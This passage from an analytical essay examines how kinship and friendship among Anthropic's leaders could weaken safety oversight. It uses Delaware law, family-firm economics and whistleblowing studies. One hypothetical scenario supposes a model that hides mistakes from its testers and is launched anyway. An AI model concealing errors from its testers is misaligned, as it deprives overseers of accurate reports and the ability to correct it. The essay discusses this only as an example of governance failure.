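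Shareholders sued in Delaware, where both companies had incorporated. The directors other than Musk settled for $60 million, which their insurers paid, and Musk went to trial. Vice Chancellor Joseph Slights applied the court's most demanding test, which requires both a fair process and a fair price. In April 2022, he found serious faults in the process. Although Musk recused himself from the final vote, he had repeatedly urged the board to consider the purchase and had spoken with the bankers who were advising Tesla on it.

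Slights nevertheless ruled for Musk, finding that SolarCity had been worth at least what Tesla paid. He gave weight to the shareholders' approval and to the work of Robyn Denholm, an independent director who had helped lead the review. Tesla had also cut its offer after its advisers discovered how little cash SolarCity had. Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the decision in June 2023.

The ruling settles whether Tesla's shareholders got fair value, but not whether Tesla would have bought the same company from strangers. For a lab with a safety mission, the second question is often more important.

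A hypothetical cousin of Dario and Daniela Amodei, the siblings who lead Anthropic, runs a company that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic buys the company for $500 million, which independent bankers consider fair, and makes the cousin head of testing. Dario and Daniela leave the room for the vote. If the cousin's methods are less thorough than a competitor's, models may pass tests they should have failed. Shareholders might gain from the faster releases, and a judge comparing the price with the value of the business would find nothing wrong.

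Delaware has also made such deals easier to defend since the SolarCity case. Under a 2025 change to its law, a controlling shareholder can usually avoid a full fairness review if a committee of disinterested directors or a vote of disinterested shareholders approves the deal, unless the deal takes the company private. At Anthropic, the directors elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust could form that committee. They would have to examine the quality of the tests as well as the price, but the law on conflicted deals gives them little reason to look beyond price.

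### When the outsider is the public

Villalonga and colleagues list four conflicts in family firms. Two of them dominate the research. The other two are between shareholders and lenders, and between relatives who own shares and relatives who do not. None of the four involves people harmed by the company's products. For an AI lab, the most important conflict may be between those who control the company and the public that bears the risk.

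An invented example shows why the usual remedies do not help. A safeguard would cost a lab $1 billion in profit but prevent $10 billion of expected harm to outsiders. Without the safeguard, the lab would expect to pay only $500 million in compensation for that harm. The safeguard would therefore leave society $9 billion better off but shareholders $500 million worse off.

If doing the right thing cost this lab $500 million, a family that owned 70% of it would lose $350 million, while the Amodeis, with 2.8%, would lose $14 million. Giving managers a larger stake, which is the remedy for the conflict between owners and managers, therefore worsens the conflict between owners and outsiders.

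A small stake gives the siblings room to choose the safeguard but no reason to, so the reason has to come from their own convictions, from other people in the company, or from outside it. Kinship could make them more or less likely to choose it. Two siblings who founded a lab because they both worried about AI may strengthen each other's resolve, or one may go along with the other's decision to skip the safeguard.

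Competition limits how far a lab's leaders can act on their convictions. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as ruling out slowing down alone. On his reading, the company will accept outside evaluators but wants any broader limits on the pace of development to apply to the whole industry. He also notes Anthropic's warning that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI to speed up its own AI research. A lab's leaders could sincerely believe that the lab does more good by staying at the frontier, but that belief is also convenient for people whose wealth and jobs depend on the lab staying there.

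### Who can enforce the public purpose

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has a legal duty to balance shareholders' returns, its public purpose and the interests of those it affects. Delaware law sets no weights for these three interests and lets very few people sue over the balance.

Only shareholders with a minimum holding can sue to enforce the duty. At a listed company, they must own, alone or together, at least 2% of the shares or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. At Anthropic's closing price on 20 November, $2 million bought about 22,500 shares. A pension fund could easily meet that threshold, and employees could pool their shares to reach it. Amazon and Google also appear to qualify, even though their shares carry no general votes, because the threshold depends on ownership.

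People who live with the risks of AI but own no shares cannot sue over how directors balance profit against the public benefit. Under Delaware law, directors owe them no duty merely because they have an interest in that benefit. Someone injured by a model could still bring an ordinary claim, but only after the harm had happened. State attorneys general supervise charities, but the law on public benefit corporations gives them no comparable role. Even the Long-Term Benefit Trust apparently could not sue based on its Class T share, because a single share with no claim on profits meets neither threshold for bringing a suit. The trustees would have to use their power to replace directors instead.

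The shareholders who can sue may not want more safety. Most holders of $2 million in stock bought it to make money, and a successful suit for greater caution could lower the value of their shares. A shareholder could also argue that the board struck the wrong balance by spending too much on safeguards.

Such a suit would also be hard to win. Directors satisfy the balancing duty if their decision is informed and disinterested, and at least some people of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Almost any decision that a board has discussed with some care can meet this test. Unless the company's charter provides otherwise, disinterested directors who get the balance wrong have not acted disloyally or in bad faith, which makes it difficult to recover money from them.

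This protection depends on the directors being disinterested, so a family tie could weaken it. Delaware judges have long doubted that directors can be impartial about close relatives. If Daniela voted to excuse her brother Dario for releasing a model too early, a shareholder could argue that she had a personal interest in the outcome. Her vote might not weaken the protection if a majority of impartial directors agreed with her. If Dario released the model without consulting the board, a shareholder would have no board decision about the balance to challenge.

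## Leniency toward relatives

Delaware judges doubt that directors can be impartial about close relatives. Economists who study the family started from the more hopeful idea that one generous relative can make the selfish ones behave well. In *A Theory of Social Interactions*, Becker (1974) argued that if the head of a household gives money to every other member, each of them, however selfish, will do whatever brings in the most income for the whole family. Economists call this the rotten kid theorem.

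Suppose a father divides the family's income equally among himself, his son and his daughter. The son finds a deal that would earn him $10,000 and cost his sister $30,000. If they all kept their own money, he would take it. But the deal lowers the family's income by $20,000, and his third of that loss is about $6,700, so he turns it down without his father having to watch or threaten him.

A son who shares his family's income will take a deal that costs a customer $30,000 and his sister nothing, because it raises the family's income by $10,000 and his share by about $3,300. Friedman, in *The Economics of Altruism*, explains that the relative who gives money and those who receive it weigh only the net effect on themselves. When relatives run an AI lab, the public is in the customer's position. Sharing money would discourage a brother from harming his sister's department, but it would give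 neither of them a reason to pay for a safeguard that protects strangers.

*A Fresh Look at the Rotten Kid Theorem* (Bergstrom, 1989) shows that the theorem protects even the family itself only under a strict condition, which is that utility must be transferable. This means that the head can move well-being from one member to another at a fixed rate by moving money. Each member's well-being must take the form A(a) × x + B(a), where x is the member's money and a stands for what everyone in the family does. B can differ between members, but A, the value of an extra dollar, must be the same for all of them.

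Bergstrom (2005), in *The Rotten Kid Theorem*, notes that the theorem generally fails once children care about how they spend their time as well as what they consume. A son who takes his afternoons off may enjoy money more, because he has time to spend it. A father who wants his gifts to do the most good will then give him more, so the son gains by working less even though the family earns less.

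### Rescuing someone who could have been careful

In his 1975 essay *The Samaritan's Dilemma*, Buchanan described how help can encourage the behaviour that makes it necessary. For example, a lab's chief executive might put her brother in charge of testing. The effort of planning the tests carefully would leave him 3 units worse off. If he doesn't plan carefully and the tests fall behind, she can lend him engineers, which would leave her 5 units worse off, or let him fail, which would leave him 10 units worse off and cause her 8 units of distress. She lends the engineers because 5 is less than 8. He expects this, so he doesn't plan the tests carefully.

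A leader would do better if she could commit to letting her relative fail, because he would then plan carefully and she would not have to bail him out. But both of them know she would bail him out, so he has no reason to believe her if she threatens not to.

The two results can arise in the same family. Bruce and Waldman (1990), in *The Rotten-Kid Theorem Meets the Samaritan's Dilemma*, extended Becker's model from one period to two and found that a parent's altruism can then produce Buchanan's problem, because a child who expects help later has less reason to save now. Dijkstra (2007), in *Samaritan vs Rotten Kid*, points out that the theories imply conflicting strategies. Becker's suggests that a generous leader can wait and see what others do, while Buchanan's suggests committing in advance. Buchanan's seems more relevant to safety work, since neglected tests often come to light only when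 somebody has to rescue the project.

The dilemma can arise without affection. *Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma* notes that Buchanan assumed nothing about why the helper helps, and finds that altruism alone does not explain the problem. A chief executive might rescue an unrelated head of testing because she needs the tests, but she could replace that person afterwards without upsetting her parents, as she might by replacing a sibling.

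### From households to companies

In the standard theory of agency costs, a sole owner who runs his own company has no other owners to cheat. Schulze, Lubatkin and two co-authors (2001), in *Agency Relationships in Family Firms*, argued that he may still have a self-control problem. Outsiders have little control over a private company, so its owner may do things that hurt both himself and the people around him. For example, a father may keep an idle son on the payroll even when he knows this lowers the value of his business.

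*Toward a theory of agency and altruism in family firms* (Schulze, Lubatkin and Dino, 2003) traced such losses to altruism. A relative who expects to be forgiven can leave work to others, which economists call free-riding. The leader checks the relative's work less, out of trust or because checking would seem insulting. When a problem comes to light, the leader finds it hard to apply the penalty the company's rules require.

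Leniency toward relatives may also worsen the conduct of unrelated employees. *The Role of Family Ties in Agency Contracts* (Gomez-Mejia, Nunez-Nickel and Gutierrez, 2001) summarises an earlier draft by Schulze's team, which used a survey of 3,860 American family-business owners. According to the draft, relatives can hold the owners hostage over important decisions, and unrelated employees who see a relative escape the consequences of poor work may start to shirk and misreport what they do. At a lab, an engineer who thinks the founder's wife will never be disciplined may stop reporting problems in her department. The founder would then hear fewer complaints and might conclude that the department was improving.

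*An organizational justice-based view of self-control and agency costs in family firms* proposes that how fairly employees feel treated depends on which controls the owners adopt and how they apply them, so the effects described above are not inevitable. The theory concerns private companies, whereas Anthropic is listed and has a board that its founders do not fully control. Its claims about weak outside control therefore apply less to Anthropic than its claims about self-control, since one founder can be lenient to another without asking the board.

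### Caring about a relative and misjudging one

Altruism bias is leniency, generosity or misjudgment toward relatives that arises from caring about them. A leader with this bias may understand a danger but hold back from acting on it, or may misjudge the relative and believe the danger is smaller than it is.

A simple rule separates the two. A leader acts on a warning about a colleague's project if

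p × H > a × L + c

where p is the chance of harm, H is the size of the harm, L is what the colleague would lose, a is the weight the leader gives to that loss, and c is the leader's own cost of acting. Take invented values of H = 1,000, L = 25 and c = 5. For a stranger whose losses the leader ignores, a is 0, so the leader acts when p is above 5/1,000, or 0.5%. For a relative with a = 0.7, the right-hand side is 17.5 + 5 = 22.5, so the leader acts only above 2.25%. The relative's project gets the benefit of the doubt until the danger is 4.5 times as likely.

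Misjudgment changes p instead. If a leader thinks every danger in the relative's project is half as likely as it really is, the true chance must be twice as high before the leader acts.

| How the leader treats the colleague | True chance of harm needed for action |
| --- | --- |
| Ignores the colleague's loss and judges the danger correctly | 0.5% |
| Ignores the colleague's loss but sees half the danger | 1% |
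| Cares (a = 0.7) and judges the danger correctly | 2.25% |
| Cares (a = 0.7) and sees half the danger | 4.5% |

None of these thresholds is right for every leader. A leader who cared about all colleagues as much as about themselves would set *a* at 1 for everybody and act above 3%. They would be slower to act than most leaders, but would not be favouring relatives.

The ratio of 4.5 stays the same however large the harm is, but it matters less in practice as the harm grows. If H were 1,000 times larger, the thresholds would be 0.0005% and 0.00225%, and almost any credible warning would exceed both. Caring about a relative should therefore have little effect on how a leader who takes the danger seriously responds to a possible catastrophe. Misjudging the probability could still be disastrous. A chief executive who assumes that a complaint about his wife comes from office rivalry may treat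 p as zero, and then he will not act however large H is.

The remedies differ too. Better evidence can correct a leader's misjudgment of a relative, but a leader who already understands the danger and holds back out of affection needs to hand the decision to someone else.

### Executives at Spanish newspapers

To test whether families overlook poor results, Gomez-Mejia and colleagues studied all 276 daily newspapers published in Spain between 1966 and 1993. Spaniards use surnames from both parents, which makes relatives easier to trace. The researchers counted a chief executive as family if he shared a surname with the owners, and an editor as family if he shared one with the chief executive. They examined whether executives kept their jobs longer when circulation grew and lost them sooner when it was volatile.

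Chief executives without family ties stayed longer if they raised average circulation above their predecessor's level, and left sooner if circulation was volatile. Neither growth nor volatility made a detectable difference to how long chief executives related to the owners stayed. The paper's abstract states the opposite, apparently by mistake.

The evidence on editors is weaker than Gomez-Mejia and colleagues suggest. The estimated effect of circulation growth during an editor's term was 0.76 for relatives of the chief executive and 0.93 for other editors. When the researchers compared circulation with the previous editor's, the estimates were 0.73 for relatives and 0.71 for others. Only the estimates for unrelated editors were statistically significant, but that group had 368 people and the related group had 51. The researchers report that the two groups differ significantly, which is hard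 to reconcile with such similar estimates. The weakness of this evidence is unfortunate because Anthropic's situation is more like that of an editor who works for a relative than that of a chief executive whose family owns the newspaper.

Gomez-Mejia and colleagues also found that newspapers survived longer after replacing a chief executive who belonged to the family, while replacing an unrelated one made no clear difference. They inferred that families had kept poor managers too long, so replacing them brought a larger benefit. In one passage on their methods, however, they describe classifying the changes by whether the new chief executive was a relative. If they did that, the result would mean that newspapers lasted longer after a relative took over, which is almost the opposite of what they concluded.

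The study measured how long executives stayed but not why they left, so it cannot separate dismissals from retirements. It is still reasonable evidence that owners give less weight to results when judging top executives who are relatives. The families in the study owned the newspapers, so they probably bore much of the financial cost of their leniency, whereas lab leaders with small ownership stakes would not.

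### Lying to the police

In hypothetical scenarios, experimenters can have a relative and a stranger commit the same offence. *Punish or Protect?* (Weidman, Sowden and colleagues, 2020) reports ten such studies with 2,847 participants. *When people close to us behave immorally* (Warren, 2019) describes the first, in which participants named nine people, from distant acquaintances such as a postal worker to a romantic partner. They imagined seeing each person commit a crime and said whether they would lie to a police officer who asked about it. They were more willing to lie for people close to them, and the gap was widest for serious crimes such as burglary.

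This can still fit the formula. A larger harm makes the leader's affection less important, but L rises along with H, since a burglar faces a heavier punishment than someone who illegally downloads a file. Something similar could happen at a lab, where a serious safety failure might end a relative's career and a minor one would only lead to an awkward meeting.

The researchers wanted to know whether people excused their friends and relatives because they thought the crimes were less wrong. Sowden, writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), says that participants knew the behaviour was wrong but thought lying served their own interests as well as the offender's. Warren adds that participants generally rated crimes by close people as just as immoral as crimes by acquaintances.

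Other studies do find some misjudgment. *Social norms are enforced by friends* (Moisuc and Brauer, 2019) cites research in which people close to the perpetrator saw a situation involving sexual violence as less of a problem. More importantly, the participants in Weidman's studies imagined seeing the crime themselves, so they had no doubt that it had happened. A chief executive who receives a warning must first decide whether to believe it. Affection may do the most damage at that point, which the police experiments don't test.

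The experiments measure what people say they would do, but they consistently find more leniency toward close people than distant ones. *Culture Shapes Moral Reasoning About Close Others* (Baldwin, Berg and colleagues, 2024) counts more than 25 such experiments, with nearly 9,000 participants. For severe offences, the difference was about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large for this kind of research.

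The size of the effect varies by culture. Baldwin and colleagues asked 361 Americans and 336 Japanese people how likely they were to protect an offender, on a scale from 1 to 6. Americans averaged 3.45 for a distant person and 4.51 for a close one, while Japanese respondents averaged 3.15 and 3.56. Gomez-Mejia's team had speculated that family ties would matter less in an individualistic country such as the United States than in Spain. The comparison with Japan does not support the idea that individualists are stricter with people close to them.

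### Replacing the sister with a friend

Suppose a chief executive is slow to act on a warning about his sister, who runs model testing. If the head of testing were instead a friend who had helped him found the company and worked beside him for ten years, he would still know how hard she had worked, want to spare her embarrassment and find it hard to believe she had been careless. The important question is how much slower he would be with his sister than with his friend.

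In *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*, Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013) asked people how likely they would be to report seven offences, ranging from stealing a dollar out of a tip jar to a fatal stabbing, on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 7 (very likely). The offender was a stranger, an acquaintance, a close friend of many years or a close relative.

| Study | Participants | Stranger | Acquaintance | Close friend | Close relative |
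| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 83 | 5.32 | 5.02 | 4.48 | 4.27 |
| Second | 142 | 5.42 | 5.16 | 4.31 | 4.00 |
| Repeat of the second | 151 | 5.23 | 4.89 | 4.09 | 3.74 |

In each study, the drop from stranger to close friend was more than three-quarters as large as the drop from stranger to relative. If the weight in the formula fell in about the same proportion, from 0.7 for a sister to 0.55 for a friend, the chief executive's threshold for acting on a warning would be roughly 1.9% for the friend, compared with 2.25% for the sister and 0.5% for a stranger. Converting survey answers into weights is only illustrative, but it suggests that a company whose founders are all old friends would have most of the problem without any relatives.

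Research on pay has similar findings. Cruz, Gómez-Mejia and Becerra (2010), in *Perceptions of benevolence and the design of agency contracts*, studied 122 Spanish family firms. Top managers' pay depended less on performance when the chief executive trusted them more. The effect was stronger for relatives but also held for unrelated managers. Loyalty to a leader can also extend well beyond friends, as at OpenAI in 2023, when most staff threatened to leave after the board dismissed Sam Altman.

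Siblings remain related after one dismisses the other, whereas many friendships end. Disciplining a relative can also involve the rest of the family. If Dario Amodei disciplined Holden Karnofsky, he would be disciplining his sister's husband as well as an employee, and might have to explain himself to other relatives. On the other hand, outsiders can identify a sibling or a spouse much more easily than a close friend, so a company can write a clear rule about relatives and check that people follow it.

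Even a sensible rule against managing relatives can leave someone reporting to a family friend. Having Karnofsky report to Jared Kaplan avoided the most obvious conflict, but Kaplan is an old colleague of both Amodeis. If friendship produces most of the leniency that kinship does, the arrangement may have achieved less than it appeared to.

### How fixed loyalty is

In their second study, Waytz and colleagues had participants write short essays on why fairness matters more than loyalty, or the reverse. Those who argued for fairness were then more willing to report a close relative, averaging 4.44 compared with 3.56 for those who argued for loyalty. The essays made almost no difference to participants' willingness to report a stranger.

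To test real behaviour, another of their experiments showed 157 online workers a poor piece of work, supposedly by a previous worker, and asked whether that person had broken the rules and should be blocked from future jobs. Workers who had written about fairness scored 4.36 on the seven-point measure of reporting, compared with 3.72 for those who had written about loyalty. The workers answered immediately after the writing task, so the results are weak evidence of how someone would behave after years of working with a brother.

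Weidman and colleagues also found that people became less protective when they thought about the situation in the third person, using their own name instead of "I". A chief executive could easily ask himself, "What should Dario do about this report?", but nobody should rely on a leader to remember to do this when a relative is in trouble.

A safety mission might counter leniency toward relatives more steadily, because it gives people something else to be loyal to. Van Houwlingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) argue that potential whistleblowers often weigh one loyalty against another, and that reminding them of the wider groups they belong to may make reporting easier. At a lab, the wider group could be everyone who would suffer if a model were unsafe. But a founder who believes the mission cannot succeed without his sister could also use it to justify protecting her.

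### From parents and children to adult siblings

Most of the theory describes a parent and a child. *Family Business as a Field of Study* (Lubatkin, Schulze and colleagues, 2006) explicitly presents the parent–child household as the basis of how family firms govern themselves. In that household, the child depends on money the parent controls.

The rotten kid theorem applies poorly to siblings like the Amodeis. It assumes a family head who gives money to the other members, but both siblings are billionaires. Dario could not easily discourage Daniela from misbehaving by sharing his income with her, and she would not need to stay in her job to keep his support.

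An adult relative who helped found the company also seems less likely to free-ride than an idle heir, because the co-founder has a reputation and a large fortune tied up in it, while the heir may have little to lose. A less successful sibling whom a founder hires later could be much more like a dependent child.

The Samaritan's dilemma carries over better. It requires only that someone would rather rescue a colleague than watch them fail, and that the colleague knows this. The self-control problem also carries over, because it concerns the leader's reluctance to enforce a rule, which does not depend on the relative being poor or younger. Siblings, however, can protect each other. Each may overlook the other's mistakes in the expectation of similar treatment, without either ever suggesting it.

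The evidence doesn't show how strong these effects are among siblings. Gomez-Mejia's team identified relatives by surname and did not separate brothers from sons. Waytz's participants imagined "a family member you're very close to", who might have been a parent, a child or a cousin. It is reasonable to expect siblings to protect each other, but not to assume they do so as much as parents protect their children.

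### Whether relatives criticise each other more freely

Trust can make criticism less risky. A sister who tells the chief executive that a release is unsafe risks less than an employee would, so c, the formula's term for what she herself loses by acting, is lower. If c is 30 for an employee who gives no weight to the chief executive's loss, the employee's threshold for speaking up is 3%. If c is 5 for the sister and she gives his loss a weight, a, of 0.7, her threshold is 2.25%. In this example, the sister acts sooner even though she cares about his loss.

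Moisuc and Brauer found some support for this among 1,386 school and university students in France. The students read about 26 kinds of bad behaviour, such as jumping the queue in the cafeteria, stealing a library book and making racist remarks. The researchers randomly described the offender as a friend, an acquaintance or a stranger. Students said they would tell the offender off in about a third of cases. That share rose by roughly 3.4 percentage points with each step from stranger to acquaintance to friend, and the effect was stronger among older students.

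The effect is modest, and telling a friend not to jump a queue is much easier than telling a brother to delay a product worth billions. The students were also predicting their own behavior. Weidman and colleagues suspected that people promise to confront a loved one partly to protect the relationship while still thinking of themselves as moral.

*The Relational Nature of Punishment* (2026) helps reconcile these results with the evidence on protection. In five experiments with 2,170 participants, people wanted the authorities to punish an offender less when the offender was close to them, but were more likely to confront and punish that offender themselves. Both tendencies were stronger in closer relationships. Relatives may therefore be franker with each other while keeping more from everyone else.

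At a lab, that could be an advantage while a problem is small. A sister who notices that her brother has rushed a test can mention it the same evening, and he may fix it before anyone has to file a report. Suppose the burden of a private talk is only 1 for her and 2 for him, and she expects him to listen. With a = 0.7, she will speak to him once the chance of harm exceeds 0.24%, whereas a leader would act formally against a stranger only at 0.5%.

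But if he doesn't listen, she won't take formal action against him until the chance exceeds 2.25%. When the chance is between those two figures, she has told the person responsible about the danger, but the board and the engineers who could check his answer may not know about it.

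## Siblings as business partners

In family-firm research, siblings who run a company together have usually inherited it. Kelin Gersick and three co-authors described the typical sequence in their 1997 book *Generation to Generation*. At first, a controlling owner, often the founder, holds most of the shares. The firm becomes a sibling partnership when the owner's children hold the shares in roughly equal parts, and a generation later it becomes a cousin consortium, with shares spread among many relatives, most of whom work elsewhere.

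Siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei hold almost identical stakes in Anthropic, so they resemble the sibling partnerships in family-firm research. But they didn't inherit the company, and each of their five co-founders owns as much as either of them. They also chose to work together, whereas children who inherit a business may become partners without wanting to. Siblings who start a company will probably get along better than siblings who inherit one, though they may also be less inclined to question each other.

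### Too close, or too far apart

Siblings who run an AI lab can endanger its safety mission by agreeing too easily or by falling out. Suppose a lab discovers, two days before a launch, that its new model sometimes hides mistakes from its testers. The chief executive thinks the fault is minor. His sister, the president, is inclined to want another week of tests, but she agrees with him after they talk at dinner. The next morning, the staff see two senior leaders approve the launch and assume that each judged it independently.

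If the siblings are rivals and the sister demands an extra week of testing, her brother suspects she wants to embarrass him in front of the board. They argue about her motives instead of the model. Employees take sides, and testers stop sharing early results with engineers who work for the other sibling.

A permanent break could do more damage, because one sibling might leave with part of the staff and start a competing lab. This is plausible, since the Amodeis and their co-founders left OpenAI to start Anthropic. A new competitor would give every lab another reason to hurry.

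A deadlock between siblings delays a release that needs both their approval, but it lets a training run continue if both must agree to stop it. A lab can therefore make a quarrel less dangerous by requiring both siblings to agree before work goes ahead, rather than before it stops.

Close siblings can also protect a safety mission, because two leaders who trust each other may find it easier to refuse investors who want a faster launch. According to Ya Libnan's report on Anthropic's draft filing, the company limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with powerful cybersecurity abilities, and chose not to build image and video generators. Those decisions are consistent with leaders who can resist commercial pressure, although the siblings' part in them is unknown.

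### Partners who inherited the company

Schulze, Lubatkin and Dino (2003), in *Exploring the Agency Consequences of Ownership Dispersion*, explain why inherited partnerships tend to deadlock. The sibling who becomes chief executive has the parent's job without the parent's authority. Each sibling cares more about their own children than their nieces and nephews, so one may want dividends to pay for college while another wants to reinvest. An unhappy partner cannot easily leave, because a private company's shares have no ready market and selling them may mean breaking with the family. When the siblings hold similar stakes, one cautious sibling can block an investment the others want.

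They tested this theory on borrowing, since a private firm that wants to grow quickly often has to take on debt. Their sample of 1,464 private American family firms came from the same survey of 3,860 owners that the team had used to study altruism. For each firm, they measured how evenly the directors shared the votes:

balance of power = (sum of the squares of the other directors' shares) ÷ (square of the largest share)

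If one sibling has 80% and the other 20%, the balance is 400 ÷ 6,400, or about 0.06. It is 1 for two siblings with 50% each, and 4 for five relatives with 20% each.

Schulze and his co-authors expected firms to borrow most when one owner dominated or when ownership was widely spread, and least when a few people had similar stakes. They found this U-shaped pattern among 764 firms in fast-growing industries but not among 700 in slower-growing ones. The effect was small. Their full model, which also included firm size and other characteristics, explained only about 6% of the variation in debt.

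The survey covered a single year, so it cannot show that equal ownership caused firms to borrow less. Schulze and colleagues say their tests lend credibility to the theory without confirming it. Only 22% of the firms had a relatively equal split, and they suggest that parents may avoid leaving their children with one. Steijvers, Voordeckers and Vandemaele later found some support for the other end of the curve. In their sample of 2,865 family firms, wider ownership was associated with better performance at the cousin-consortium stage.

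The pressures behind this kind of deadlock are weak at Anthropic. Neither Amodei needs a dividend, and both own shares in a listed company, though a founder who quits gives up their vote in the Founder LLC. The formula covers only the five largest holders, and the founders' equal votes would score 4 on it. That is about four standard deviations above the sample average of 0.70, so the curve offers no useful prediction for Anthropic.

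Rivalry among heirs may also drain money from a company. Bertrand, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *Mixing Family With Business*, assembled family trees for 93 of Thailand's largest business families, partly from the memorial books that Thai families publish for funerals. They matched the relatives to shareholdings, board seats and company accounts from 1996. After adjusting for industry and company size, they found that each additional son of the founder was associated with a return on assets about 0.34 percentage points lower, compared with an average return of only 3%. The pattern appeared in the nearly half of families whose founder had died, but the number of sons made no significant difference while the founder was alive.

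One proposed explanation is that brothers race to take money out of the business before the others do. Suppose two brothers own equal shares of a company that will be worth 120 if neither takes money out, so each would have 60. If only one diverts money to a business of his own, he ends up with 70 and his brother with 20. If both do it, the company suffers and each ends up with 40. Each brother does better by diverting money whatever the other does, so both do it, and each ends up with 20 less than if they had cooperated. While their father is alive, he can punish whichever brother starts.

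The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Private companies did worse when the sons' control exceeded their ownership, as the theory predicts, but listed companies did better. Bertrand and colleagues also acknowledge that families with many sons may simply appoint relatives instead of more capable outsiders.

More importantly for Anthropic, the family trees leave out the founders' brothers and sisters, so the Thai results are evidence about heirs, not about siblings who start a company together. Sibling founders of a listed AI lab would find it hard to divert cash unnoticed, but they could still compete for computing power and good engineers. If one sibling hoarded chips for a new model, the other's safety tests might have to wait.

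### Partners who founded the company

Studies of new companies fit Anthropic's situation better. Ensley and Pearson (2005) expected family ties to make the leaders of new ventures more cohesive in *An Exploratory Comparison of the Behavioral Dynamics of Top Management Teams*. They compared 224 top teams from the Inc. 500, an annual list of America's fastest-growing private companies. Of these, 44 included a parent and child, 78 included other relatives such as siblings or cousins, and 102 had no relatives, according to ScienceBlog's *Parent/child businesses stronger than those of cousins and colleagues* (2005).

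Ensley and Pearson's expectation held for parents and children, who had less personal conflict than unrelated colleagues and agreed more about strategy. Teams of siblings, cousins and more distant relatives were less cohesive and less confident in their abilities than unrelated teams, and they had more personal conflict. Cousins may account for some of this, because the study grouped them with siblings. The Inc. 500 also leaves out companies that had already failed because their leaders quarrelled.

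Ensley and Pearson treated personal conflict as harmful and disagreement about ideas as useful. Parent–child teams had less of both. Such a team may be pleasant to work in but still launch a dangerous model because nobody challenges the plan.

Personal conflict seems to hurt family firms. Eddleston and Kellermanns (2007) studied top managers at 60 American family firms. According to the summary in R&R Magazine's *Healthy family relationships*, firms whose relatives trusted each other and behaved altruistically performed better, while firms that managed conflict badly performed worse. The study measured business performance, so any effect on safety is an inference, based on the idea that people who dislike each other are probably slower to share bad news.

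In *Relational Embeddedness and Firm Growth* (2018), Bird and Zellweger used data on all private firms in Sweden over three years and found that firms run by spouses grew faster than those run by siblings. They attribute this to greater trust, a stronger shared identity and more mutual obligation between spouses. If they are right, Daniela's marriage to Holden Karnofsky may create stronger loyalty than her relationship with her brother, even though Karnofsky holds a less senior post.

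The largest body of evidence on founding teams comes from Noam Wasserman, who studied nearly 10,000 founders of technology and life-science start-ups. *Can relationship counseling save your startup* (Fetsch, 2015) reports that 43% of the founding teams consisted of friends, about 25% of former co-workers and 11% of relatives. *The Founder's Dilemmas* (Wasserman, 2012) reports that teams of friends and relatives were the least stable and tended to lose a founder sooner. Wasserman adds in a video, *Founder's Dilemmas*, that family teams were even less stable than teams of friends. Former co-workers stayed together longest.

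Wasserman attributes the problems of founding teams of friends or relatives to what he calls the "playing with fire" gap. Founders avoid awkward subjects with people they love, even though quarrels with those people do the most harm outside work. They find it hard, for example, to tell a best friend that he is no longer good enough for his job. Wasserman also thinks these teams have the widest range of results, from the most successful to the most disastrous.

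His warning concerns people who know each other socially but have not worked together. The Amodeis had both worked at OpenAI, so they fit both his least stable category of team, relatives, and his most stable, former co-workers.

*Don't Start a Company with Your Friends* (Grant, 2014) reports that each friendship within a founding team raised the rate at which founders left by 28.6%. Anthropic's seven founders form 21 pairs. If every pair were friends and the effect compounded, they would have left at nearly 200 times the rate for a team with no friendships (1.286 to the power of 21). All seven were still there when the company went public, so the estimate cannot be extrapolated to a team like this one.

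A founder's departure is also a poor measure of bad decisions, because a founder may leave after an honest argument that the team couldn't resolve, and a team that never loses anyone may be avoiding such arguments.

### Famous brothers

Mukesh and Anil Ambani took over India's Reliance group after their father died in 2002 without leaving a will. They feuded until their mother brokered a split in 2005, which gave Mukesh oil and petrochemicals and Anil telecoms, power and finance. Patrick and John Collison, by contrast, founded the payments company Stripe in 2010 and were still running it together fifteen years later.

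Siblings who found a company together can fall out, just as heirs can. Adolf and Rudolf Dassler built a German shoe company together, quarreled, and in 1948 divided it into the businesses that became Adidas and Puma. The brothers in these examples are famous because their companies grew large and, in two of the cases, because their quarrels were spectacular. Siblings who quietly closed a small firm, or who put up with each other for thirty years, rarely become examples, so a few famous pairs can show which outcomes are possible but not how common they are.

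### How the Amodeis divide the work

*They Run Anthropic. They Want to Keep It Weird* (Jin, Zeff and Hagey, 2026), a Wall Street Journal profile, describes Daniela as the "keeper" of Anthropic's culture. 凤凰网's *从拒绝马斯克到掌管Anthropic，这对兄妹的故事比AI更离奇* (2026), a Chinese account of the same profile, adds that she runs daily operations and the whole executive team, while Dario has only one direct report. Daniela says he makes the company ambitious and she makes it succeed. Dario was a physicist, whereas *Dispatch from Anthropic* (Cox, 2026) describes Daniela as a former student of English literature.

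This clear division of roles should reduce rivalry, since neither sibling has to compete for the other's job. Their pay is also close enough that they have little reason to resent each other. In 2025, Dario received nearly $18 million, mostly in stock and options, and Daniela received $16.4 million, making her the company's second-highest-paid executive.

Equal rewards can cause trouble if the work becomes unequal. Wasserman writes that the two founders of Zipcar, a car-sharing company, agreed early on to split their shares equally. Robin Chase then worked intensely on the company for a year and a half while her partner kept her day job, and Chase came to regret the deal bitterly. Anthropic's seven founders also hold equal stakes, though each is now so rich that a somewhat larger share would make little practical difference.

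Dividing the work also makes the siblings less able to check each other. Daniela may defer to Dario on whether a model is dangerous, and he may defer to her on whether the testing team has enough people. If overworked testers miss a dangerous ability, each sibling might assume that the other has dealt with the problem.

Daniela is presumably Dario's only direct report. If so, much of what he learns about the other executives comes through his sister. If her team includes Jared Kaplan, who was managing Karnofsky in 2025, then Karnofsky's manager reports to Karnofsky's wife. The arrangement that kept Karnofsky from reporting to a relative would then cover only his direct manager.

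凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的"抽象"B面* (2026), a translation of a profile in The Information, reports that Dario seldom listens to people outside his inner circle, which would make his sister's candour more important. When a director proposed a publicity campaign about the benefits of AI, he refused on the spot because he thought the subject too grave. Anthropic's filing describes a "low-ego, truth-seeking environment", but the company was writing for investors and is hardly a neutral judge of its own culture. If the profile is right, Daniela may be one of the few people who can change her brother's mind about a risky release, so her silence would be hard to make up for.

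### A chief executive whose sister chairs the board

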